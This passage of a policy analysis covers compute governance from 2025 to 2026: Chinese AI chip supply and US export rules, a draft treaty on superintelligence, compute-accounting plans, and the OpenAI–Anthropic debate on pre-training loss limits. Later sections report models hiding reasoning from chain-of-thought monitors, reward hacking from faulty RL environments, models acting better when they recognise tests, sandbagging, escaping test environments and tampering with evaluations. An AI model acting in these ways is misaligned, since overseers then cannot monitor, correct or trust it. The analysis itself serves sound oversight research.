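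Huawei may have done better than these figures suggest. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025. The article does not name its source. If the 2025 figure is right, Huawei shipped more chips in those six months than the Commerce Department expected all of China to make that year. At the 2026 rate, it would ship about 1.1 million chips in the year, slightly above McGuire's central assumption of 1 million and well below his high assumption of 2 million.

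Chips vary in quality, so the table expresses each source in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The conversion uses a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, performed 60 per cent as well as an H100.

| Source | Reported quantity | H100-equivalents | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, first half of 2026 | 572,000 | Up to about 340,000 | Unnamed source; newer models are slower on paper |
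| H200s in use by large internet companies | About 10,000 each for several companies | Tens of thousands | Anonymous sources |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | 600,000, mostly idle | Conflicts with Nvidia's sales |
| Nvidia A800s and H800s bought by October 2023 | Hundreds of thousands | Unclear; an A800 is about a third of an H100 | Mix of models; some may have left service |
| American chips rented abroad | No reliable count | Unknown | Data centres rarely name their customers |

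The table leaves out H20s and the output of Huawei's Chinese competitors, so its rows do not add up to a national total. If the report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is correct, a decision by Beijing to admit them would add almost twice as much computing power as Huawei supplied in half a year.

Renting may be the largest source of new computing power for Chinese users. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA. At the October quarter's rate, direct sales to China would bring in less than $10 billion a year. But the forecast is a poor measure of Chinese renting, because the rules also restrict sales to other customers in five countries. Kress said that Nvidia would lose no revenue overall because it had a backlog of buyers for its newest chips. Sales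 to those buyers would not replace the chips that Nvidia's Chinese users had lost.

### A domestic industry or a shortage

The former congressman writing in Townhall argues that the American controls created the market that Huawei now serves. He compares them to a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He fears that chip buyers will do the same, and that American firms will lose the foreign sales that help pay for their research. The Trump administration made a related argument for the January rule when Kessler said, in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

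Separate controls on chipmaking weaken the comparison with satellites. Huawei has customers and designs, but the United States and its allies restrict the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, and the United States restricts the memory that goes into them. McGuire argues that these controls have kept Huawei from making enough chips to meet demand. Even on his high assumptions, the computing power it produces would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's plans include no chip better than the H200 until late 2027, and the chips it scheduled for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C. The Institute for Progress put China's output at 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026. It concluded that imported chips would add to China's supply without displacing Chinese ones, because Huawei could already sell everything it made.

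Events in 2026 contradicted part of this. Washington offered China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, but Beijing kept most of them out. McGuire had thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers, since their government had not yet restricted that chip. Both were probably right that the companies needed more computing power, but they underestimated how much of it the government would give up to protect its own chip industry.

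Much of the dispute comes from comparing Huawei with different things. Its shipments nearly doubled in a year, but Nvidia was growing from a far larger base. The useful comparison for substitution is between the chips China gained at home and those it went without. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 272,000 chips per half-year, or about 330,000 H100-equivalents over a full year, while the January cap would have allowed nearly a million. Even if the shortage of American chips caused all of Huawei's growth, the extra chips made up for only about a third of what the cap would have allowed.

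This calculation covers one year and relies on an unnamed source for Huawei's shipments. Another doubling of Huawei's growth would raise the share to two-thirds, provided its chips did not get worse. Some of the growth would have happened without American limits, because Chinese subsidies and purchasing rules favoured domestic chips. Tang and Tran found that permission to buy the H200 did not seem to change China's push for self-sufficiency, so removing the controls would not necessarily have stopped Huawei's rise.

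Congress has since moved to tighten the rules. In early December 2026, lawmakers agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill had not yet passed. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. The Chip Security Act is meant to show which country an exported chip ends up in. The Match Act would further restrict chipmaking equipment and press allied suppliers to do the same, making it harder for Huawei to expand. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three.

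## Proposals to count all AI compute, 2025–2026

The American rule on rented chips still lets a customer use several unlinked data centres at once while staying below the threshold in each. Some researchers want rules that leave far less uncovered. A draft treaty would put nearly every sizeable group of AI chips in the world under inspection, and a separate plan would make AI companies account for every hour their chips run. No government has adopted either proposal.

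### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they think it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The draft sets four main thresholds:

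| Threshold | What the draft requires | What it is there to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | No training above it | New models near the 2025 frontier |
| 10²³ operations | No post-training above it | Big upgrades to models that already exist |
| 10²² operations | Approval and monitoring of training | Medium-sized runs, especially those with new methods |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and inspection of the cluster | Hardware that could reach the other thresholds unseen |

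The ban on training starts slightly below the amount of compute used to train strong models from 2025. DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

The post-training limit deals with models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not recall those models, but they could try to limit how much people improve them. The limit of 10²³ operations is about 3 per cent of the compute used to train V3 originally. Under the European guidelines, a company could use ten times as much on the same model before it normally became a provider itself. Even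 3 per cent may allow large improvements, since Pistillo and Villalobos cited a method that greatly improved performance with 1 per cent or less.

Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the operations. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, on site, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body would also use runs of this size to check whether algorithms were improving in spite of the treaty.

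The cluster threshold turns a limit on total operations into a limit on hardware. Sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need at least two years to train a prohibited model. Scher and colleagues say the cluster threshold may have to fall to eight H100s. They start at sixteen because smaller clusters are harder to find.

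The definitions block several of the substitutes that weaken other thresholds. Training includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play as well as pre-training. Post-training has the lower limit, so a developer would be worse off moving operations into it. Using lower-precision numbers would not reduce the developer's total either, because it would have to count the operations it performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher.

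A developer could still make up for limited compute with better algorithms, so the draft restricts research on them. Historically, the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now would match one of 8 × 10²⁵ today. Keeping the same protection would then require lowering the cluster threshold from 16 H100s to a fifth of one, less than the processing power of a single RTX 4090 gaming card. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a limit on compute last.

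Inference is the main thing the draft leaves open. Companies could keep running their existing models in registered data centres, and cleverer prompting does not count as training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models could not do much towards building superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The draft concedes that inspectors would need to know much more about what each chip is doing once inference itself is dangerous.

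### Eight proposals, four sets of numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Besides this draft, three of them give thresholds: a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The rest deal mainly with methods of verification. The cluster sizes below are the proposed limits on operations per second, converted into H100s at 16-bit speed.

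| Proposal | Ban on training above | Supervision of training above | Limit on post-training | Supervision of clusters above | Ban on clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 10²³ | 16 H100s | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence for changes that raise capability | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
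| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | None | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

The proposals' cluster thresholds matter as much as the thousandfold spread in the compute levels at which they would ban training. A cluster just below Aguirre's supervision threshold, running at full speed, would take about four months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which his supervision of training begins. The equivalent cluster under *A Narrow Path* would take more than three years. Aguirre's version therefore depends more on developers reporting their own runs, as the 2023 US executive order did.

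Only the draft agreement gives a number for post-training. A proposal could omit one for new models if its total included every stage of training. Existing models are harder, because a ban on training above 10²⁵ operations does not by itself settle whether a company may keep improving a model that passed 10²⁵ before the treaty began. If it may, the ban would shift investment to reinforcement learning on old models, which is already the source of much recent progress.

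### Many small clusters

The draft agreement covers clusters split between data centres, which the American order of 2023 did not. Chips form one cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work together at any speed. The draft also forbids breaking up a cluster to escape registration. Spreading a large run over many small sites would therefore be illegal, but it might go undetected.

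Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a computer simulation to examine this and found that a well-funded developer using known methods could exceed 10²⁴ operations within two years without any one site passing the 16-H100 threshold. The finding carries some weight because it is unwelcome to Rahman's own institute, where Scher and colleagues also work. However, the simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, and its estimated costs rise steeply for the largest runs because training becomes less efficient as more sites take part. Small clusters are still a poor substitute for a large data centre, but they may be enough to get around a threshold this low.

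If all AI compute counted, inspectors would have to watch small clusters too. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this would require very invasive monitoring. It would also be technically difficult. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks much like a hotel's or a hospital's. Both figures are for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them.

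Rahman proposes remedies that rely less on finding buildings. One is to base registration on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The memory at a site limits the size of the model it can hold, so a developer with little memory at each site has to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient. The draft agreement's definition now includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman also recommends tracking chips, searching financial records for unexplained purchases, and protecting employees who report violations.

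New chips would be the easiest to track because only a few companies control key steps in their production. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most advanced processors. Chips already sold would be harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

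Developers have good reasons to spread training over many sites even without a threshold. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball pointed out that a company short of electricity at one site could use several, that universities could pool their chips, and that Chinese developers needed to make the most of the chips they could get. A growing number of distributed runs would therefore be weak evidence that developers were avoiding a threshold. Distributed training methods would improve with or without a treaty, so the draft also restricts research on them.

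### Which chips and which uses

The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, but adds that the term may include other chips that owners can repurpose for it. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates the two groups and leave the details to an annex. In practice they rely on total processing power, regardless of the chips' intended use. Gaming cards therefore don't get the leniency they have under the American export rules. Under the draft, 48 RTX 4090s in one building would need registration.

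The same choice also covers much computing that has nothing to do with AI. The draft's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer, so one used only to forecast the weather would have to be inspected. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips and leaves to later research whether gaming cards or ordinary processors could also be used to break a treaty.

Exempted uses create another boundary. The technical body could allow training above 10²⁴ operations for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and anything else its director considered safe, unless the United States or China objected. This would give developers a reason to present general models as medical ones. Doing so would be harder than claiming an exemption under the European guidelines, because the technical body would oversee the training run. But a medical model that answers doctors' questions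 needs a broad command of language, so officials would still have to decide how much general ability to allow.

Foreign inspectors would also have less physical access to military and intelligence sites, where verification would rely more on automatic monitoring. Governments would be unlikely to sign without such a provision, but it would make these sites the natural place to hide work from other countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal inspections could weaken support for the treaty.

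### Accounting for every hour

Dean and Larsen propose leaving the chips where they are and counting what AI companies do with them. Each company would log all its computing in chip-hours, along with the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. It would also record the code and data used in research jobs, and whether it later trained on customer traffic. The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

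Capabilities work means any computing that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and running models internally for any of these purposes. The definition covers teacher models, reward models and synthetic data, parts of which the European count leaves out. A company would also gain nothing by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, though it could gain from doing so under a limit on pre-training loss.

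Companies would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each report would describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or a similar channel, where a false statement carries real liability.

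In their example, capabilities work takes 66 per cent of compute without a limit, including 2 percentage points for customer traffic that the company trains on. Other customer traffic takes 19 per cent, checks for misuse take 4 per cent, other research takes 4 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle. Under the limit, capabilities work falls to 20 per cent and customers get 51 per cent, which leaves 29 per cent for everything else.

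If the company's total compute stayed the same, this would cut capabilities work by 70 per cent. But the limit applies to the share of compute, not the amount, so a company that grew to 3.3 times its original size could do as much capabilities work with 20 per cent of its compute as it once did with 66. If its compute doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), it would reach that size in about 21 months. It could get there sooner by buying chips to serve more customers, because any increase in total compute would raise the amount allowed for capabilities work. A regulator who wanted to hold capabilities work steady would have to keep lowering the percentage or set a limit in chip-hours.

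The reported research share also depends on how a company converts between chips. As the comparison of the H200 and B30A showed, a newer chip can look much faster if its rating uses 4-bit arithmetic. If a company rated its newest chips that way, used them to serve customers and kept older ones for research, it would report too low a research share. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish the conversion ratios so that outsiders could at least recalculate the shares.

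### Research that improves both safety and capability

Dean and Larsen say they cannot give a crisp definition of capabilities work. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large gains in capability with compute it has assigned to another category, so they count mixed work as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield similarly prefer a definition that counts too much.

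Dean and Larsen's definition could discourage work that has both safety and commercial benefits. If a team trains a model to follow instructions more reliably, the model becomes less likely to do something harmful, and customers will pay more for it. Under the definition, the team would have to compete with the rest of the company for the 20 per cent, and managers might well prefer projects with a surer commercial return. But if mixed work were exempt, a company could find some safety benefit in almost any experiment and carry on as before.

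The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and doubts that a regulator who knows less than the company could separate the two. It would instead require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, with some exceptions for sensitive code. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors.

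The AI Futures Project still expects some of the published safety work to advance capabilities. Its modelling assumed that this would have the same effect as spending another 5 per cent of compute directly on capabilities research, which would raise that research's effective share from 5 to 10 per cent. Publication might also make the safety research less useful, because companies would be reluctant to run it on their latest models and methods. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

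Serving customers can also overlap with capabilities work. An outside firm could use a model to produce training data and sell it back to the developer. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer traffic, whereas Dean and Larsen would allow training on customer traffic but count that traffic as capabilities work. IFP proposes a similar shift towards inference and new applications, but only after automated AI research has passed a threshold for serious risk. Until then, companies would have no reason under its plan to relabel anything.

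### Ordinary computing, trade secrets and foreign inspectors

The draft agreement would affect many people who have no interest in building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that very few individuals own that many. Large data centres could remain privately owned, subject to inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

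That answer will weaken if chips keep getting cheaper. At the rate of decline Heim and Koessler cited, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $100,000 five years later, which many small laboratories and design studios could afford. The draft's ban on designing more efficient AI chips might slow the trend, but only by holding back a technology that ordinary users want. Transformer's argument that compute thresholds protect startups was about thresholds set above GPT-4, so it does not apply to a threshold that a hobbyist could reach in a week with 16 chips.

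Companies would have to show training code and data to inspectors from rival countries, and governments would have to admit those inspectors to sites they consider sensitive. Researchers could face interviews and checks on where they work. To limit the harm from this access, the draft would keep code and data on site where possible, log who sees them and forbid inspectors to remove storage devices. It cites the American nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, but it treats such precedents as evidence only that governments have accepted similar measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

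Automatic monitoring could be less intrusive, but most of the technology does not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, were the least developed. Chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Electricity records are available now, but they are not enough on their own to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. The draft suggests connecting chips with slow cables, so that they could run trained models but not train large ones. Better distributed training methods, which need far less communication between machines, would undermine that too.

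Dean and Larsen's plan intrudes less, because only the auditor needs the full records. A country could also adopt it alone, which raises the objection that its companies would fall behind foreign rivals. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States would probably lose only part of its lead. This conclusion depends on estimates of how much Chinese developers gain by copying, which nobody can measure directly.

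### Counting a general-purpose technology

Ball objects to more than the burden on particular owners. He regards AI as a discovery about nature, which governments do not control by default, and fears that trying to control it would resemble the "War on Drugs", with developers hiding their work. Arms control usually deals with objects that have few civilian uses. A government can estimate roughly what its rival can destroy by counting warheads, but it can't tell from a count of chips whether they are training a dangerous model or recommending films.

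Scher and colleagues agree that bans are usually a poor way to manage technology, but justify their proposal by the size of the danger. They compare their inspections to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets countries use nuclear material for electricity while checking that they do not divert it to weapons. The comparison answers part of Ball's objection, because inspectors can monitor how people use something instead of banning it. But a country needs specialised plants to enrich uranium further or reprocess spent fuel before it can use the material in a bomb. The owner of a registered data centre can switch from permitted to prohibited work by loading different software, so inspectors would have to monitor the work itself continuously.

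Dean and Larsen count the work directly, which suits a general-purpose technology better, and exempt everyone outside the AI industry. But someone then has to decide which companies belong to that industry. A cloud provider, a car maker or a bank could train a large model without describing itself as an AI company, and an AI company under a limit could pay one of them to do so.

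## Limits on pre-training and the growth of reinforcement learning, late 2026

Dean and Larsen's plan covers every stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based mainly on one stage, pre-training. Anthropic replied that developers could respect such a limit and still build much stronger models through reinforcement learning (RL). Both companies supported their arguments by publishing measurements that AI developers normally keep secret.

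### What pre-training loss measures

In pre-training, a language model learns to give a probability to every possible next token. Testers then show it text it has not seen before. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gives to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower loss means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, calls the loss log-perplexity and measures it on OpenAI's own code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, gives a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a much newer model. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Because this gain compounds with each token, GPT-6.2 Astra would give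 a 100-token passage of real code about 1.6 million times as much probability as GPT-4o would.

Losses are hard to compare between companies because each company uses its own test data and its own method of splitting text into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same 1,000-byte file, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested dividing by bytes instead, which removes this difference. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model using OpenAI's data and tokens, but Suleyman called its access to them a special case, according to thezvi.

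OpenAI's series may not be fully consistent either. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for this.

### OpenAI's reasons

Pachocki regards pre-training as the source of a model's intelligence and thinks RL and other later methods mostly bring out abilities the model already has. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in writing. Once the loss fell below 0.8, OpenAI's models became very good at cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems.

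Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November. Pachocki thinks a limit on loss could make developers stop and prepare for abilities that nobody yet knows how to test. thezvi doubts that the history proves so much, because many other things about the models improved while loss fell, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics.

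Pachocki also expects loss to remain informative for longer than ordinary benchmarks, on which successive models soon reach the top scores. Another advantage for a regulator is that loss, unlike training compute, reflects improvements in algorithms. A developer that learns to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations could train a stronger model under a compute threshold, but not under a loss limit. Pachocki thinks AI systems could find many such improvements as soon as 2027, faster than researchers could learn to control the resulting models.

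Pachocki is also worried about monitoring. Developers use other models to check a reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. A stronger base model, meaning one that has been pre-trained but not trained further, can do more reasoning without writing it down, so the monitor has less to check. OpenAI found that its models could do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss fell, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat harder to read, according to 凤凰网. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and stay within it until they reach a safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

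### Higher scores at the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it would make a poor limit by itself, partly because it does not depend on RL. He supported this with figures for both companies' models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
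| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measured the loss of its own models, on different scales. Anthropic computed all the capability scores with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) explains that Anthropic follows Epoch AI's method but adds its internal benchmarks. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so comparisons within a company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

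Epoch AI has published its own scores for two of the OpenAI models, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. Anthropic's figure for o3 is slightly above Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval, which ends at 148.5, but the difference is too small to affect Kaplan's argument. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A regulator trying to keep models below a dangerous level of capability needs an upper bound, and Kaplan says that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

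A large fall in loss can also produce less visible progress than expected. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, but that the capability index had not accelerated comparably. This makes it harder to choose a loss that corresponds to a particular level of danger, though it does not refute Pachocki, who cares most about abilities that existing benchmarks miss.

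The table shows that developers can raise capability a great deal after pre-training. It does not isolate the effect of RL, because reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also use more compute for each answer. The earlier comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning suggested that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, and a loss limit covers neither.

Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing loss, and he had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but OpenAI had not proposed that. Pachocki did not specify the other measurements, which would have to cover RL and reasoning for his limit to work.

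### Would a limit push developers towards RL?

Kaplan predicts that developers under a loss limit would train smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more intensive RL to them. They might also move some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage to keep it outside the limit. The figures support his premise that later training can add a lot of capability at a constant loss, but they provide no test of his prediction, because no developer in the table faced a loss limit.

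RL was already growing for other reasons. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's emphasis on post-training in GPT-5 to competition and pressure to release the model quickly. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that RL made up more than half of the company's training work in February 2026. Six months earlier, it had probably been less than a quarter. Scale AI profits from demand for RL, and its workload doesn't measure how developers divide their compute. Still, a rise in RL after a loss limit would be weak evidence of substitution unless it exceeded the growth already under way.

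Developers had not given up on pre-training either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's figures as evidence that it was still improving. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three Sonnet models between mid-2024 and early 2025. It then fell to 0.250 in April 2026, 0.237 with Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 0.225 with an internal model in November. A limit at 0.279 would have had little effect on Anthropic in early 2025, but by late 2026 it would have cut off a major source of progress and given the company a much stronger reason to look for substitutes.

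RL might not fully replace the lost pre-training. Epoch AI believes OpenAI did as much post-training on GPT-5 as it could in the time available. Doing more would have required data it did not have, or more experiments than it had the compute or time to run. But a lasting limit would give developers time to overcome these problems and free up some of the money they now spend on pre-training. Rane thinks RL also has fundamental limits in preparing models for situations they have not seen, while Larsen, Lifland and Westover think post-training alone might achieve much more.

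The closest thing to a real test is a limit Anthropic set for itself. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related teams. But it continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic is the only source for these claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pre-training begins.

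### Making the loss look worse

A developer could also avoid the limit without changing how much it spends on each stage. Kaplan warns that several technical choices can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. One is how to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model. Lowering it at the end of pre-training usually reduces the loss considerably, so a developer that postponed this until later training would report a higher loss. A developer could also use a different training objective, such as one for models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time.

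*L*, the least a developer can lose by staying below a threshold, could be close to zero here, because customers pay for the finished model and do not care about its pre-training loss. A company might then change how it trains or measures the base model to avoid even a mild obligation. Kaplan thinks a capability score measured after training would be harder to manipulate, because a company that wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. Auditors would still have to look for models trained to do badly on tests.

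Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. These measurements would cover most of the gains that a loss limit misses, but companies would get some of the results only after training the model. A shared index would also need public or jointly controlled benchmarks, because other companies cannot run Anthropic's internal ones.

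### Stronger base models or heavier RL

Kaplan thinks a loss limit could be less effective at slowing AI and could also make AI more dangerous. A mistake in the scoring used for RL can teach a model to pursue the score instead of doing the task. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (simulated tasks with their own scoring), and intensive training can magnify the effect of an error in just one. 凤凰网 reports that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents of models misbehaving.

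Anthropic also published results from an automated audit of four models post-trained at the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or disobeying instructions. The scores, from the smallest base model to the largest, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan infers that stronger base models learn more from alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

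This is thin evidence for his larger claim. The comparison covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better during the audit than it would elsewhere. Anthropic also did not compare different amounts of RL on the same base model, which would test more directly whether replacing pre-training with RL makes a model less safe.

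Kaplan accepts that stronger base models may hide more of their reasoning. IT之家 reports that he found Claude Mythos 5.1 better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought on request. But he argues that developers can strengthen their monitors along with their models, and use them to catch specific acts such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation. This would help once a model acted, but it would not reveal a plan that the model never wrote down, which is what concerns Pachocki.

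Neither company's concern justifies leaving the other stage unrestricted. Developers should limit base models and accept more RL if hidden reasoning is the main danger, or do the reverse if faulty rewards are worse. The public evidence does not settle which is riskier, so there is a good case for measuring both stages before choosing which to limit strictly.

### How much compute Claude models used

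On the same day as Kaplan's reply, Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer. Kaplan repeated the claim in his post, so some reports, including IT之家's, credit it to him.

The claim fits what Anthropic told Ethan Mollick in early 2025, after he wrote an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By Mollick's account, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company said that the model was not trained with 10²⁶ operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's price, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. If so, better algorithms have since let it reach the frontier with less growth in compute than it expected.

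It is unclear whether the 2026 figures include RL, synthetic data or the training of earlier models that Anthropic reused. 凤凰网 describes them as the compute for a single training run, but neither it nor Faisal specifies which stages Anthropic counted. Kaplan said that RL, synthetic data and experiments still take vast amounts of compute, which may mean that some of it falls outside the total.

The difference could determine whether California's SB 53, which counts RL compute, covers a model. Outsiders cannot check which stages the figures cover. METR reviewed internal data for a report on Anthropic's progress in November, but the company redacted details of what was speeding up that progress, which McCandlish called commercially sensitive (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

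Kaplan goes further and says that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it placed no limits on its own research. If he is right, a cap at that level would do little to slow progress. Companies would keep putting compute into experiments, synthetic data and RL outside the final run, which they already have commercial reasons to do.

### The proposed threshold of 10²⁵

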